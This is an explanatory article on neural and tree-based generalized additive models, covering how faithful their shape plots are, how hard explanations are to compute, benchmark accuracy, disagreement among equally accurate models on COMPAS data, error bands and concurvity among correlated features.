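The plots are exact even where the model has learned almost nothing. In Agarwal and colleagues' intensive-care plots, the curves from different training runs diverge widely where the background is white, which marks regions with few patients. Beyond the range of the data, a ReLU network continues in a straight line, so an extreme value can make an enormous contribution to the prediction, while a network of capped ExU units eventually becomes flat, much like an EBM. A plot that stops at the largest training value shows neither behaviour.

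The final model is also usually an ensemble. For their accuracy tests, Agarwal and colleagues combined 20 NAMs trained on different splits of the data, and they plotted each member's curve as a thin, semi-transparent line. These curves show how much the training runs agree, but no single member makes the final prediction. If the ensemble averages the members' scores, it is a GAM, and the average of their curves is its exact plot. If it averages their probabilities, it is no longer exactly additive, because the average probability differs from the probability at the average score.

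A plot can be exact and still be hard to interpret if nobody knows what its feature means. To protect confidentiality, the publishers of the credit-card fraud data left only the time and amount of each transaction unaltered and replaced the other features with principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the originals. The NAM has a curve for each component, so an auditor can read off exactly how much a value of 2 on a given component adds to the score. But nobody outside the company that holds the original data can say what that value represents, so outside experts can't check the curve against what they know. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that GAMs are interpretable only if their features are.

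Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even familiar features are not enough if the curves are too irregular to compare with what experts know. For example, an EBM predicting survival on the Titanic had such uneven curves for age and fare that their trends were hard to see.

### Which questions are easy to answer from the curves?

An auditor can easily read one contribution off a plot, but may also want to understand decisions, which depend on all the curves together. Suppose a lender approves a loan if the score is at least zero. One applicant gets +2.0 for income, +0.5 for existing debt and +0.3 for age, a total of 2.8. The lowest points on the three curves are −1.0, −1.5 and −0.2, so the score could drop by up to 3.0 if income alone changed, 2.0 if debt alone changed and 0.5 if age alone changed.

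These three numbers are enough to explain the decision in two ways. If her income stays the same, the lowest possible score is 2.0 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so her income alone guarantees approval. A set of features that guarantees a decision is called a sufficient reason. Changing her income alone could also reverse the decision, since it could lower the score by more than 2.8. With more features, a program sorts them by how much each could lower the score and goes down the list until it has enough features to guarantee or reverse the decision.

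*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) examines when such questions can be answered efficiently. In the table below, "easy" means that an algorithm can answer the question in time polynomial in the model's size. "Hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP or a similarly unlikely equality holds.

| Question | Any GAM, few possible values per feature | Spline GAM, continuous features | NAM or EBM, continuous features |
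|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees this decision? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| How few features would have to change to reverse it? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Does this feature never affect any decision? | Hard | Easy | Hard |
| If some features stay fixed, what share of all cases gets the same decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| What is a feature's Shapley value for a numerical prediction? | Easy | Easy | Hard |
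| What is its Shapley value for a yes-or-no decision? | Hard | Hard | Hard |

The first two rows depend on finding the highest and lowest points of each curve. If a feature has only a few possible values, a program can try them all, whatever the type of model. For a spline, it can calculate the extremes with a formula. For a neural network with a continuous input, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding them is hard in general.

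That proof concerns how the work grows as networks get larger, so it doesn't rule out checking every piece of a network as small as those of Agarwal and colleagues. The result for EBMs matters even less in practice, because a program only has to go through their lookup tables. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing continuous features into intervals to make hard questions easy.

The third row is surprising because a feature can be irrelevant even when its curve is not flat. If the features are discrete, a curve may rise and fall without ever moving a case across the threshold, and checking this requires searching through combinations of the other features. With continuous features and splines, a feature is irrelevant only if its curve is flat, which is easy to check.

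SHAP assigns each feature a share of the model's output, called its Shapley value. If the features are independent, as Bassan and colleagues assume, a feature's Shapley value for a GAM's score is its contribution minus its average contribution, which a centred plot already shows. A yes-or-no decision applies a threshold to the score, so the result is no longer additive and Shapley values become hard to calculate. For features with few values, rounding the model's numbers to limited precision makes two of the hard calculations manageable: Shapley values for decisions and the share of cases that keep the same decision.

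Bassan and colleagues also compare NAMs and EBMs with ordinary neural networks and tree ensembles. When each feature has few possible values, the additive models are easier to explain in most of these ways. With continuous features, their only clear advantage is in finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is still hard. So an additive structure does not make every explanation easy to compute, although the contributions are always available.

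### What neural networks add, and what they cost

Agarwal and colleagues present flexibility as the advantage of NAMs over EBMs, because neural networks can share parts between tasks or serve as components of larger models. They do not argue that NAMs are more accurate.

One example is a NAM that predicts reoffending from records of criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida. Trained on men and women together, it gave Black defendants higher scores than white or Asian defendants, which the researchers took as a sign that the data may be racially biased. They then treated men and women as two related tasks. In this version, each feature has several small networks, and each task combines them in its own weighted sum, so there is still one curve per feature for each task. The AUC rose only from 0.737 to 0.739, but the race curves for men and women differed. Compared with men of the same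 group, Black women had a lower predicted risk, and white and Hispanic women had a higher one. Men made up 81% of the data, so the original race curve had mostly described them. The small gain in AUC is weak evidence that the pattern for women is stable, so the pattern would need checking on new data.

In a second example, a NAM produced the settings for another model, which predicted mortality among over 3,000 Covid-19 patients based on their treatment. In the NAM's curves, anti-clotting drugs appeared to help less as a marker of inflammation rose. These curves show only associations in patient records, although Agarwal and colleagues describe them as estimated treatment benefits.

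The main drawback is computation, since every feature needs its own network. The neural basis model, which Radenovic and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces the separate networks with a single shared one. This network takes one number and returns, say, 100 outputs, called basis functions. The shape function for each feature is a weighted sum of these outputs, and only the 100 weights differ between features. The plots are exact in the same sense as before, because a weighted sum of functions of age is still a function of age. Zhang and colleagues note a theoretical result that the number of basis functions needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

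In the versions that Kishimoto and colleagues tested, a NAM has 6,721 parameters per feature, while a neural basis model has 64,044 for the shared network and 100 more per feature. With 10 features the totals are about equal, but with 500 features the NAM has 3.4 million parameters and the neural basis model has 114,000. The neural basis model therefore saves memory when there are many features, but each prediction takes almost ten times as many multiplications because the shared network is larger than each of the NAM's networks and has to run once for every feature. With a term for every pair of features, neither design could run on more than about 100 features.

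Kishimoto and colleagues therefore let the model select a fixed number of features during training, which also leaves fewer plots to inspect. On a dataset of clothing images with 784 features, a NAM's accuracy was 86.3% with all the features, 86.0% with 500, and 82.0% with 50.

Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2024), in *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models*, simplify the networks much further. Each shape function is a weighted sum of 100 fixed cosine waves, and training finds only the weights. There is a single best set of weights, so the random starting weights don't affect the solution. On a small lending dataset, one pass through the data took 0.05 seconds, versus 3.5 for a neural basis model and 5.5 for a NAM. The NAM's curves on this dataset were so uneven that the researchers questioned how interpretable they were.

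### How accurate are neural additive models?

The original comparison by Agarwal and colleagues covered four datasets. RMSE, the root mean square error, measures the typical size of an error, so lower is better:

| Model | Deaths in intensive care (AUC) | Card fraud (AUC) | California house prices (RMSE) | Credit scores (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
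| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The differences between the NAM and the EBM are all smaller than the variation between test folds. On house prices, the NAM closes about 70% of the gap between linear regression and the unrestricted network. The remaining gap suggests that interactions matter there.

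Neither the EBM nor the NAM was consistently better in later comparisons either. Zhang, Barr and Paisley compared them on 14 datasets, and the EBM did better on eight and the NAM on six, mostly by small margins. Kishimoto and colleagues used six datasets with between 561 and 5,000 features, and the NAM beat the EBM on five. But plain logistic regression beat every GAM on two of the six, so the curves did not improve accuracy on those two.

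Pairwise terms make a larger difference than the choice between trees and networks. In Koike's experiments on California house prices, adding pairwise terms to an EBM that had only curves lowered its error from 0.550 to 0.462. That was about the same as or better than XGBoost and a deep network, neither of which was tuned. On bicycle rentals, pairwise terms lowered the EBM's error from 99.8 to 49.4.

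A broader survey supports the view that GAMs often lose little accuracy. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers with 430 datasets and found no consistent advantage for either type of model. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, though this advantage shrank over time. Many of the papers left out details of the data or the networks, so it is hard to know how strong the competing models were.

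GAMs do much worse than the best current models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continuously updated benchmark of 51 carefully chosen datasets. It ranks models by Elo rating, the system used in chess, with a default random forest fixed at 1,000 points. A model with a 400-point lead over another is expected to beat it on 91% of datasets. When the benchmark started, the strongest models were boosted trees and deep networks, with foundation models ahead on small datasets. Tabular foundation models are large networks already trained on huge numbers of other tables, usually artificial ones, and can predict on a new table without further training.

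By late October 2026, foundation models held all of the top ten places. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full ranking of 99 entries:

| Model | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,948 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned and ensembled | 1,411 |
| EBM, tuned and ensembled | 1,254 |
| EBM, default settings | 1,192 |
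| Linear model, tuned and ensembled | 988 |

These ratings imply that the tuned EBM should beat the linear model on about 82% of datasets but lose to LightGBM on 71% and to Kumo-Tabular on 98%. Elo is based on how often a model wins, not by how much, so an EBM may lose often and still be accurate enough for a given purpose. But the early finding that readable models lose almost no accuracy came from comparisons with XGBoost and ordinary networks, and the best models now rank well above both. None of the 99 entries is a NAM, so the only evidence of how one would rank is that NAMs nearly tied with EBMs in smaller studies.

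## Do equally accurate additive models draw the same curves?

Two GAMs can predict equally well from the same data and still have very different curves. Chang and colleagues demonstrated this by training nine GAM algorithms on ten classification datasets from medicine, finance, retail and criminal justice. Five of the algorithms matter most here:

- The ordinary EBM updates its features in rotation.
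- The best-first EBM, a variant that the researchers made for comparison, always updates the feature that reduces the error most.
- The XGBoost GAM limits each of XGBoost's boosted trees to a single split so that it cannot learn interactions.
- The spline GAM fits smooth curves.
- The fused lasso additive model (FLAM) gives every distinct value of a feature its own height and penalizes differences between neighbouring heights. This produces flat stretches with occasional jumps.

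On average across the datasets, the ordinary EBM and the XGBoost GAM reached an AUC of 0.866, the spline GAM 0.865, FLAM 0.864 and logistic regression 0.853. The top four are too close for an auditor to prefer one on accuracy, so it matters whether their plots agree.

### One set of defendants, different race curves

Equally accurate additive models produced different curves on the COMPAS dataset. COMPAS is a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published the Broward County records mentioned earlier, and researchers have since used them to train their own models. Chang and colleagues used 6,172 of these records, with six features.

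The best-first EBM had an AUC of 0.745, the ordinary EBM and the spline GAM 0.743, and FLAM 0.742. These differences are much smaller than the variation between training runs, about 0.015. Yet the best-first EBM's curve for race was almost flat, while the other three models' curves showed clear differences between racial groups. For length of stay in jail, FLAM's curve was flat but the spline GAM's rose steeply. Chang and colleagues give this rise as an example of splines extrapolating too confidently where there are few cases.

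The two EBMs differ only in how they choose features. The ordinary EBM updates every feature equally often, while the best-first EBM always picks the strongest one. Race has a modest effect compared with the other features, and features that correlate with it carry some of the same information. The best-first EBM can therefore use those features to fit the shared pattern before it updates race. Chang and colleagues call a model sparse if it relies on few features and dense if it uses many. Because the current EBM software mixes in greedy steps by default, a new EBM may have a flatter race curve than the one in this study.

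To measure sparsity, the researchers calculated each model's feature density. They started with the intercept alone and added the model's curves back one at a time, always choosing the curve that reduced the error most. The density is close to 0 if one or two curves bring the error down to its final level, and close to 50 if the error falls steadily until the last curve. The ordinary EBM averaged 20.4 and the best-first EBM 16.2. But the measure does not show which features a model neglects. On COMPAS, FLAM and the best-first EBM have almost the same density (17.2 and 17.0), although only one has a flat race curve.

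Agarwal and colleagues trained a NAM on the Broward County records and concluded from its higher scores for Black defendants that both the model and the data may be racially biased. The race curve is direct evidence about the model but weaker evidence about the data, since the best-first EBM predicted equally well with almost no race effect. A flat race curve does not show that the data are free of bias, because correlated features may carry the same pattern. Race curves also cannot show where a pattern comes from. The outcome in these records is a new arrest, so a higher score could reflect differences in policing as well as in offending.

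Agarwal and colleagues, like Caruana, recommend deleting such a curve after training instead of removing the feature beforehand. Removing the feature before training would probably spread the bias to correlated features. Whether deletion works depends on the algorithm. In the best-first EBM, correlated features have probably absorbed much of the pattern already, so deleting the nearly flat race curve would change very little.

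### Do sparse models harm small groups?

Chang and colleagues argue that sparse models can be unfair to minorities, because a feature that matters only to a small group hardly affects the overall error. They compared log loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and a model that always predicts 50% scores 0.693. The results for COMPAS, which do not include a figure for Hispanic defendants, were:

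| Group | Defendants | Ordinary EBM | Best-first EBM | EBM trained without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.591 |
| White | 2,103 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Other | 343 | 0.542 | 0.550 | 0.544 |
| Asian | 31 | 0.470 | 0.500 | 0.498 |
| Native American | 11 | 0.571 | 0.558 | 0.579 |

For the 31 Asian defendants, the best-first EBM's loss was 6% higher than the ordinary EBM's, and about the same as if the model had been trained without race. The difference of 0.030 per person adds up to 0.93 for the whole group, and a single defendant could account for all of it if the probability the model gave to the actual outcome fell from 50% to 20%. For the 11 Native American defendants, the sparse model had a lower loss, but the difference was even smaller. Neither result is enough to show that sparsity helps or harms a group.

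The researchers' second dataset, which uses census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, has larger groups. The loss of the sparse best-first EBM was 5% higher overall, but 7% higher for 311 American Indian and Eskimo people and 19% higher for 271 people recorded as "other". This supports the argument better, although the sparse model was worse for every group, so the two models were not equally good by this measure. The strongest evidence comes from training the ordinary EBM without the sex feature, which raised the loss by 5.8% for 10,771 women and by only 1.5% for 21,790 men.

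### Which curves are closest to the truth?

A model's accuracy depends on the sum of its curves, so it does not reliably measure how faithfully each curve represents the data. Chang and colleagues tried two other measures.

On the real data, they trained each algorithm on five random halves of the training set and averaged the predictions. Averaging removes much of the error from the particular sample, leaving mostly noise in the outcomes and bias, the error an algorithm makes because it cannot represent the pattern. The noise is the same for every algorithm, so differences in the remaining error reflect bias. The XGBoost GAM had the lowest bias, followed by FLAM, but their predictions varied more from sample to sample than those of the EBM and the spline GAM. This method assesses only the total prediction, so a model could have low bias and still divide the contributions wrongly among correlated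 features.

The other measure compares curves directly, which requires data with known curves. The researchers kept the real features of six datasets but replaced the outcomes with a GAM's predictions, so that GAM's curves were the true curves. They repeated this with five kinds of GAM, producing thirty datasets, and checked how well each algorithm recovered the true curves.

Each algorithm best recovered the kind of curve it produces. The spline GAM recovered blood-pressure curves generated by a spline but not those generated by FLAM, and FLAM did the reverse. The tree-based models drew jumps in blood pressure even when the true curve was smooth. Splines can also smooth out real jumps. In the intensive-care data, the spline GAM could not follow the sharp drop caused by filled-in lung measurements, so it bent the curve over a wide range and underestimated the risk for patients with nearby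 values.

Since nobody knows in advance what kind of curve real data contain, Chang and colleagues looked at the worst case. They scored the algorithms from 0 (furthest from the true curves) to 100 (closest) for each kind of truth, and kept each algorithm's lowest score:

| Algorithm | Average AUC on real data | Feature density | Worst-case fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAM | 0.864 | 17.2 | 53.8 |
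| XGBoost GAM | 0.866 | 18.8 | 52.2 |
| Ordinary EBM | 0.866 | 20.4 | 38.1 |
| Spline GAM | 0.865 | 19.3 | 35.1 |
| Best-first EBM | 0.862 | 16.2 | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | 0.853 | 19.4 | 20.3 |

The scores are relative, so a score of 53.8 does not mean FLAM got about half of each curve right. The results also varied by dataset. On a breast-cancer dataset with 569 cases, logistic regression had the best worst-case score and the EBM scored 0.

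The spline GAM was the most likely to predict accurately but draw poor curves, especially when the true curves had jumps. However, three of the five kinds of true curve (EBM, XGBoost and FLAM) consist of steps, which puts splines at a disadvantage in any average over the thirty datasets. The researchers also left out the small datasets common in research on splines, where smoothing may help most.

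Chang and colleagues, who include Caruana, a developer of the EBM, recommend tree-based GAMs. The EBM comes out slightly ahead of the XGBoost GAM when they add up its ranks on six properties, but these include high feature density and the ability to detect anomalies, which may not matter to an auditor. On worst-case fidelity alone, the EBM was barely better than the spline GAM. The results support fitting several kinds of GAM more strongly than they support trusting one of them.

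### A range of curves instead of one

A single algorithm can also produce different curves when its settings change. In *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025), Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues trained 92 versions of an EBM to predict bicycle rentals, varying only which minor features to leave out, how many pairwise terms to include, how finely to divide each feature, and whether some curves had to move in one direction. All 92 had comparable accuracy, but some had a few coarse steps where others had detailed, jagged curves. The researchers used this variety to match models to users' preferences, but a developer could also use it to choose the version whose plots look most acceptable.

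The Rashomon set is the set of all models of one class that are nearly as accurate as the best one. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. An auditor who could search this set could check whether a pattern appears in every good model or only in the one she is examining. Zhong, Chen and colleagues developed a way to do this in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023).

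Their GAMs have step-shaped curves, so a list of step heights, w, describes the whole model. The loss combines prediction error with small penalties on the heights and on the number of steps. A model belongs to the Rashomon set if its loss is below a chosen limit, which in most of their examples is 1% above the loss of a good reference model. The set contains infinitely many models, so the method approximates it with a simple shape:

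1. Fix the places where the steps occur and find the best heights.
2. Measure how fast the loss rises as the heights move away from the best ones in each direction. Near its minimum the loss is shaped roughly like a bowl, so the models below the limit fill an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension per step. Its formula is (w − c)ᵀ Q (w − c) ≤ 1, where c is the centre and the matrix Q determines how far the ellipsoid extends in each direction.
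3. Draw random models from the ellipsoid and calculate their losses. Adjust c and Q to make the ellipsoid as large as possible while keeping almost all of these models below the limit.
4. To explore models with fewer steps, require neighbouring steps to have equal heights. This cuts a slice through the ellipsoid, and the slice is itself an ellipsoid.

The ellipsoid is long in directions where the curves can change a lot without hurting accuracy. For example, a long direction might raise one curve and lower another, leaving the predictions nearly unchanged. Step 3 took between 300 and 1,100 seconds on three of the datasets, but a slice takes less than a thousandth of a second.

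An auditor can then search the ellipsoid for the models that rely least and most on a given feature. Zhong and colleagues measure reliance by the average distance of a feature's curve from zero across the data. In a diabetes dataset of 768 women, blood glucose was the most important feature in every good model. An auditor could use the same calculation to find how little a good COMPAS model can rely on race.

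The method can also test an expert's edits. The diabetes model had a jump in its blood-pressure curve at about 60. Zhong and colleagues found a good model whose curve fell steadily instead. But when they removed the jump by hand, by raising the left side or setting both sides to the same height, the edited model fell outside the Rashomon set. The program returned the closest good models, which kept a small step. GAM Changer, by contrast, does not search for a better model near the edited one.

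Sudden jumps are easy to check by drawing models at random. Zhong and colleagues drew 10,000 good models of the intensive-care data and looked at a sharp dip near 330 in the curve for lung function. The dip was present in 7,012 of them, and in some of the others the curve jumped upward instead. The affected interval contains only 0.012% of the data, or about three patients, so its height makes almost no difference to the loss. (An interval this small cannot contain the large group of patients with filled-in values, so the result does not undermine the missing-data explanation.)

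These ranges depend on the loss limit, the penalties and the type of curve. The set contains no splines or NAMs, so a feature that is important in every good sparse step model might matter less in another kind of GAM. There are also a huge number of ways to place the steps, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge they do not yet know how to present them all to a person.

### What do error bands cover?

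Error bands can miss these disagreements because they usually show how much one algorithm's curve varies when the data or the random starting point changes. For example, the race curve of a best-first EBM could have a narrow band around zero because every refit uses the same greedy rule. Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to map the Rashomon set by refitting logistic regressions and EBMs to resampled data. The refits were often too similar to trace the set's boundary.

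The usual bands can be far too narrow even as a measure of one algorithm's uncertainty. Fang and colleagues simulated additive data with 1,000 cases and computed 95% intervals for an EBM's total prediction from 250 refits. With 5 features, only 29% of the intervals contained the value they should have covered, and with 20 features, 51% did. The EBM's typical error with 5 features was 0.51, but its intervals extended only about 0.19 to either side. The researchers' own intervals were almost seven times as wide and achieved the correct 95% coverage, although their model's predictions were less accurate, with a typical error of 0.66. Their theory assumes that the outcome is a sum of one-feature functions without sudden jumps and that the features do not overlap too much.

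The thin lines in a NAM ensemble's plots have a similar limitation, because every member uses the same kind of hidden unit. On the intensive-care data, ExU units produced jumpier curves than ReLU units with the same accuracy, but the lines of a ReLU ensemble do not show this.

Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles*, calculate a band for each curve without training an ensemble. Their model, LA-NAM, finds the best weights for its networks, then uses the Laplace approximation to represent the range of plausible weights as a bell-shaped distribution. The distribution is narrow where a small change in a weight would make the fit much worse and wide where it would make little difference. The spread of the weights gives a credible interval, a band that should contain the curve with a stated probability if the model's assumptions hold.

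LA-NAM also learns a separate penalty for each feature network. If the data provide little evidence for a curve, the penalty grows until it effectively switches the network off. LA-NAM correctly ignored the one irrelevant feature in an artificial dataset. On 14 real datasets, it gave better probability estimates than an ordinary NAM on 13 and tied on one. But the penalties encourage smooth curves, so a real jump could lie outside the band. And a model that switches features off could hide a weak pattern that correlated features also carry, as the best-first EBM did.

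To keep the calculation manageable, LA-NAM assumes that the uncertainties of different curves are unrelated. The band around one curve therefore shows how far it could move while all the others stay still. When features are correlated, the band is misleading because one curve can often move much further if another moves to compensate. For two features with straight-line effects, a correlation of 0.9 and weak penalties, the correct bands would be about 2.3 times as wide. Bouchiat and colleagues recognize that the real uncertainties may be related, and they separately calculate these relations to decide which pairwise terms to add.

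Retraining on new data, which insurers do regularly, also tests how much a curve can move. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) measures this by taking the squared difference between each feature's old and new curves, averaging it over the policyholders, and adding up the results. On a dataset of 163,212 policyholders, a linear model changed least, a spline GAM changed most, and an EBM was in between. The spline GAM's change came mainly from the curve for vehicle age, at high ages, where there were few vehicles. Much of the EBM's change came from pairwise terms present in only one of the two versions.

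Large changes in the curves did not always change an individual's predicted claims, because a rise in one curve could cancel a fall in another. An insurer that monitors only its prices could miss such a change, and an audit of the old plots may not apply to the new model. Côté and Côté reduced the problem by starting the new model from the old one's predictions. This at least halved the instability of the EBM's curves in eight of nine tests, and usually reduced performance by less than 1%. But stable curves are not necessarily correct, and the linear model was stable partly because its curves can only be straight lines.

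### When different methods agree

Different methods sometimes find the same curves. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) compared four ways of fitting an additive model to the California house-price data, which have eight features for 20,433 small districts. The first was a NAM, and the second used backfitting with a small neural network for each feature. The third used a single shared network and obtained each curve by varying one feature while holding the others at their averages. The fourth was a bagged ensemble of single-split trees.

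The curves for median income matched over the whole range. Those for house age, latitude and longitude matched wherever there were many districts, even though the two geographic curves have several peaks. The curves differed mainly at extreme values of average rooms, bedrooms and occupancy, which occur in only a handful of districts. Di Cecco concludes that the best additive model of these data is a single, well-determined solution. He argues that if two methods produce different curves where data are plentiful, at least one has not fully converged.

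The COMPAS results suggest that this rule is too strong. The data included thousands of Black and white defendants, yet the models learned different effects for race. The best-first EBM may have stopped too early, but its AUC was as good as any other model's, so an auditor would have had no sign of this. Even when fully converged, algorithms with different penalties can produce different curves. The datasets also differ. Rosenberger and colleagues note that many different models are especially likely to perform equally well when the outcome is noisy, and reoffending is hard to predict from six features.

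The models also agree less closely on house prices than they appear to. The tree ensemble was more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.338, against 0.376 to 0.388 for the three neural methods. Di Cecco attributes this advantage partly to sharp geographic boundaries, which smooth networks have trouble reproducing. Curves that look alike on a plot can therefore differ in details that affect prediction.

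Di Cecco cautions that average rooms and average bedrooms have a correlation above 0.8, so one of their curves can rise while the other falls with almost no effect on the predictions. This is known as concurvity. The methods may agree on these two curves partly because they all tend towards smooth solutions, even though the data would allow others.

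## What happens to the curves when features are correlated?

Concurvity means that functions of some features can exactly or nearly reproduce a function of another feature. The plots then depend on how the algorithm happened to divide the shared pattern among the features.

Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, give a formal definition. Perfect concurvity exists if the model can learn functions g₁ to g_K, not all zero, and a constant c such that, for every case in the data,

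c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_K(x_K) = 0

The ambiguity follows in one step. Suppose training has produced an intercept b and curves f₁ to f_K. Choose any number t, add t·g_k to each curve f_k, and add t·c to the intercept. The new score is

(b + t·c) + Σ (f_k + t·g_k) = (b + Σ f_k) + t·(c + Σ g_k) = old score + t·0

Every prediction on the data stays the same, so accuracy does too. Since t can be any number, infinitely many sets of curves fit equally well, and each set is an exact plot of its own model. Centring the curves removes this freedom only when the g's are constants, because non-constant curves that each average zero can still cancel each other.

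Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani showed in 1989 that the curves of an additive model with a standard kind of smoothness penalty are unique if there is no concurvity, according to *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017).

A table of correlations between features cannot rule out concurvity, because the usual correlation coefficient measures only straight-line relationships. Siems and colleagues drew x₁ from a bell curve centred on zero and set x₂ to its absolute value. The two have zero correlation, yet |x₁| − x₂ is always 0. When the outcome was x₂ itself, a NAM used both features, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

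Features derived from time can also be correlated. NeuralProphet, a forecasting program, can add a daily curve to a weekly one, building each from waves that fit a whole number of times into the day or week. The seventh weekly wave repeats every 24 hours, so it is identical to the first daily wave. By default the program uses only three weekly waves, which avoids the overlap but can fit the data poorly. When Siems and colleagues allowed 400 waves of each kind, the fit improved, but both curves developed rapid oscillations that cancelled each other out.

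Ordinary tables rarely contain exact duplicates like this, but near-duplicates are more common. *Fast stable direct fitting and smoothness selection for Generalized Additive Models* (2007) simulates a feature equal to the cube of another plus a little noise, and reports that existing software failed to fit the model satisfactorily. The simulation is extreme, but the paper describes such problems as "not uncommon" in real data with many features, where they are usually harder to spot.

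### Two identical features

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training case, and that the outcome y equals x₁. A linear model fits perfectly as long as its two slopes add up to 1:

| Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Prediction at (1, 1) | Prediction at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 3 |

The first model's plots show x₂ having no effect, the second's show the two features mattering equally, and the third's show x₂ lowering the outcome. The training data cannot show which is correct because they contain no case like (1, 0), where the features differ. Test data from the same source will not contain one either, so all three models will have perfect test accuracy.

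The difference matters when one feature changes and the other doesn't. An auditor makes such a change when she asks what the model would have predicted for the same person with a different x₁. It can also happen by accident, for example if x₁ and x₂ are readings from two sensors and one breaks.

More flexible models have the same problem. Kuskova (2026), in *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, studies an extension of additive neural networks for time series and argues that whether a decomposition is unique depends on the region the data occupy, whatever the architecture. If the inputs fill only a thin slice of the possible space, different decompositions can agree on all the observed data but disagree elsewhere.

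The training algorithm therefore determines which of the equivalent models an auditor sees. Training on the features in rotation will give x₁ and x₂ roughly equal slopes, while a greedy algorithm may assign the whole effect to one of them.

### Strong but imperfect correlation

If the features differ in at least some cases, a linear regression has a single best solution, but the data may determine it poorly. With two features whose correlation is r, the variance of each estimated slope is 1 / (1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This is because the slope of x₁ can be estimated only from the part of x₁ that x₂ does not reproduce, which is a share 1 − r² of its variance.

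At a correlation of 0.95, the factor is 1 / (1 − 0.9025), or about 10. The typical error of the slope is therefore about three times as large, and offsetting it would take about ten times as many cases. The factor is only 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8, which is roughly the correlation between average rooms and average bedrooms in the house-price data that Di Cecco used, but it rises to 50 at 0.99.

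The estimate of the two slopes' sum, by contrast, becomes more precise as the correlation rises. If each slope would have a variance of 1 without correlation, their sum has a variance of 2 / (1 + r), which falls from 2 for uncorrelated features to about 1.03 at a correlation of 0.95. The data can therefore show clearly what happens when both features rise together without showing which of them is responsible.

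*Short-term health impacts of air pollution in Canada* found this pattern with fine particles and nitrogen dioxide, which tend to rise and fall together. The curve linking deaths to a combined measure of both pollutants rose more clearly, and with less uncertainty, than the separate curve for either. A regulator could use the combined curve to decide whether to act on traffic fumes as a whole, but would need the separate curves, where the evidence is weaker, to choose which pollutant to limit.

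Air pollution research also provides the best-known case of concurvity causing problems in practice. Studies in this field relate daily deaths to daily pollution, and include smooth curves for season and weather, which affect both. In 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency was finalizing a review of the evidence on particles when statisticians discovered that a widely used GAM program could overestimate the effect of pollution and understate the uncertainty (Dominici, McDermott and Hastie, 2004, *Improved Semi-Parametric Time Series Models of Air Pollution and Mortality*).

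One of two separate faults was that the program's default settings let it stop too early. Backfitting converges slowly when features are correlated. For two straight-line effects with a correlation of 0.95, each cycle leaves 90% of the remaining error, so 36% of the original error remains after ten cycles. Because each cycle changes so little, a loose stopping rule can end the process while one feature's curve still includes part of another's effect.

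Stricter settings solved that problem. The other problem was the formula for the uncertainty, which used an approximation that breaks down under concurvity. *A New Variance Estimator for Parameters of Semiparametric Generalized Additive Models* (Flanders, Klein and Tolbert, 2005) reports that the program's variance estimates were up to 50% too small in simulations. A variance estimate that is 50% too small makes a confidence interval about 30% too narrow.

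### Penalizing correlated curves

Siems and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity during training. Their method, a concurvity regularizer, adds a penalty for correlated contributions, so that training minimizes

error + λ · (average of |Corr(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j))| over all pairs of features)

The penalty lies between 0 and 1, and λ sets its weight. It applies to the contributions, not the raw features, whose correlation is fixed by the data. If every contribution varies and no two are correlated, no combination of them can cancel out.

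In the example of two identical features, the slope pairs (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2) both receive the maximum penalty because the two contributions are perfectly correlated, positively in the first case and negatively in the second. The model can avoid the penalty by giving one feature a flat curve, so it ends up near (1, 0) or (0, 1). The output penalty of Agarwal and colleagues favours (0.5, 0.5). Two sensible penalties therefore lead to different plots, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

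Siems and colleagues tested the regularizer on artificial data in which the outcome equaled x₁ and x₂ was irrelevant, with 40 random starts for each setting. When the features were independent, the NAM found the right answer with or without the regularizer. When they were identical, the unregularized NAM used both, while the regularized one picked either x₁ or x₂, depending on the random start. At a correlation of 0.9, the regularized NAM picked x₁, the correct feature, more often.

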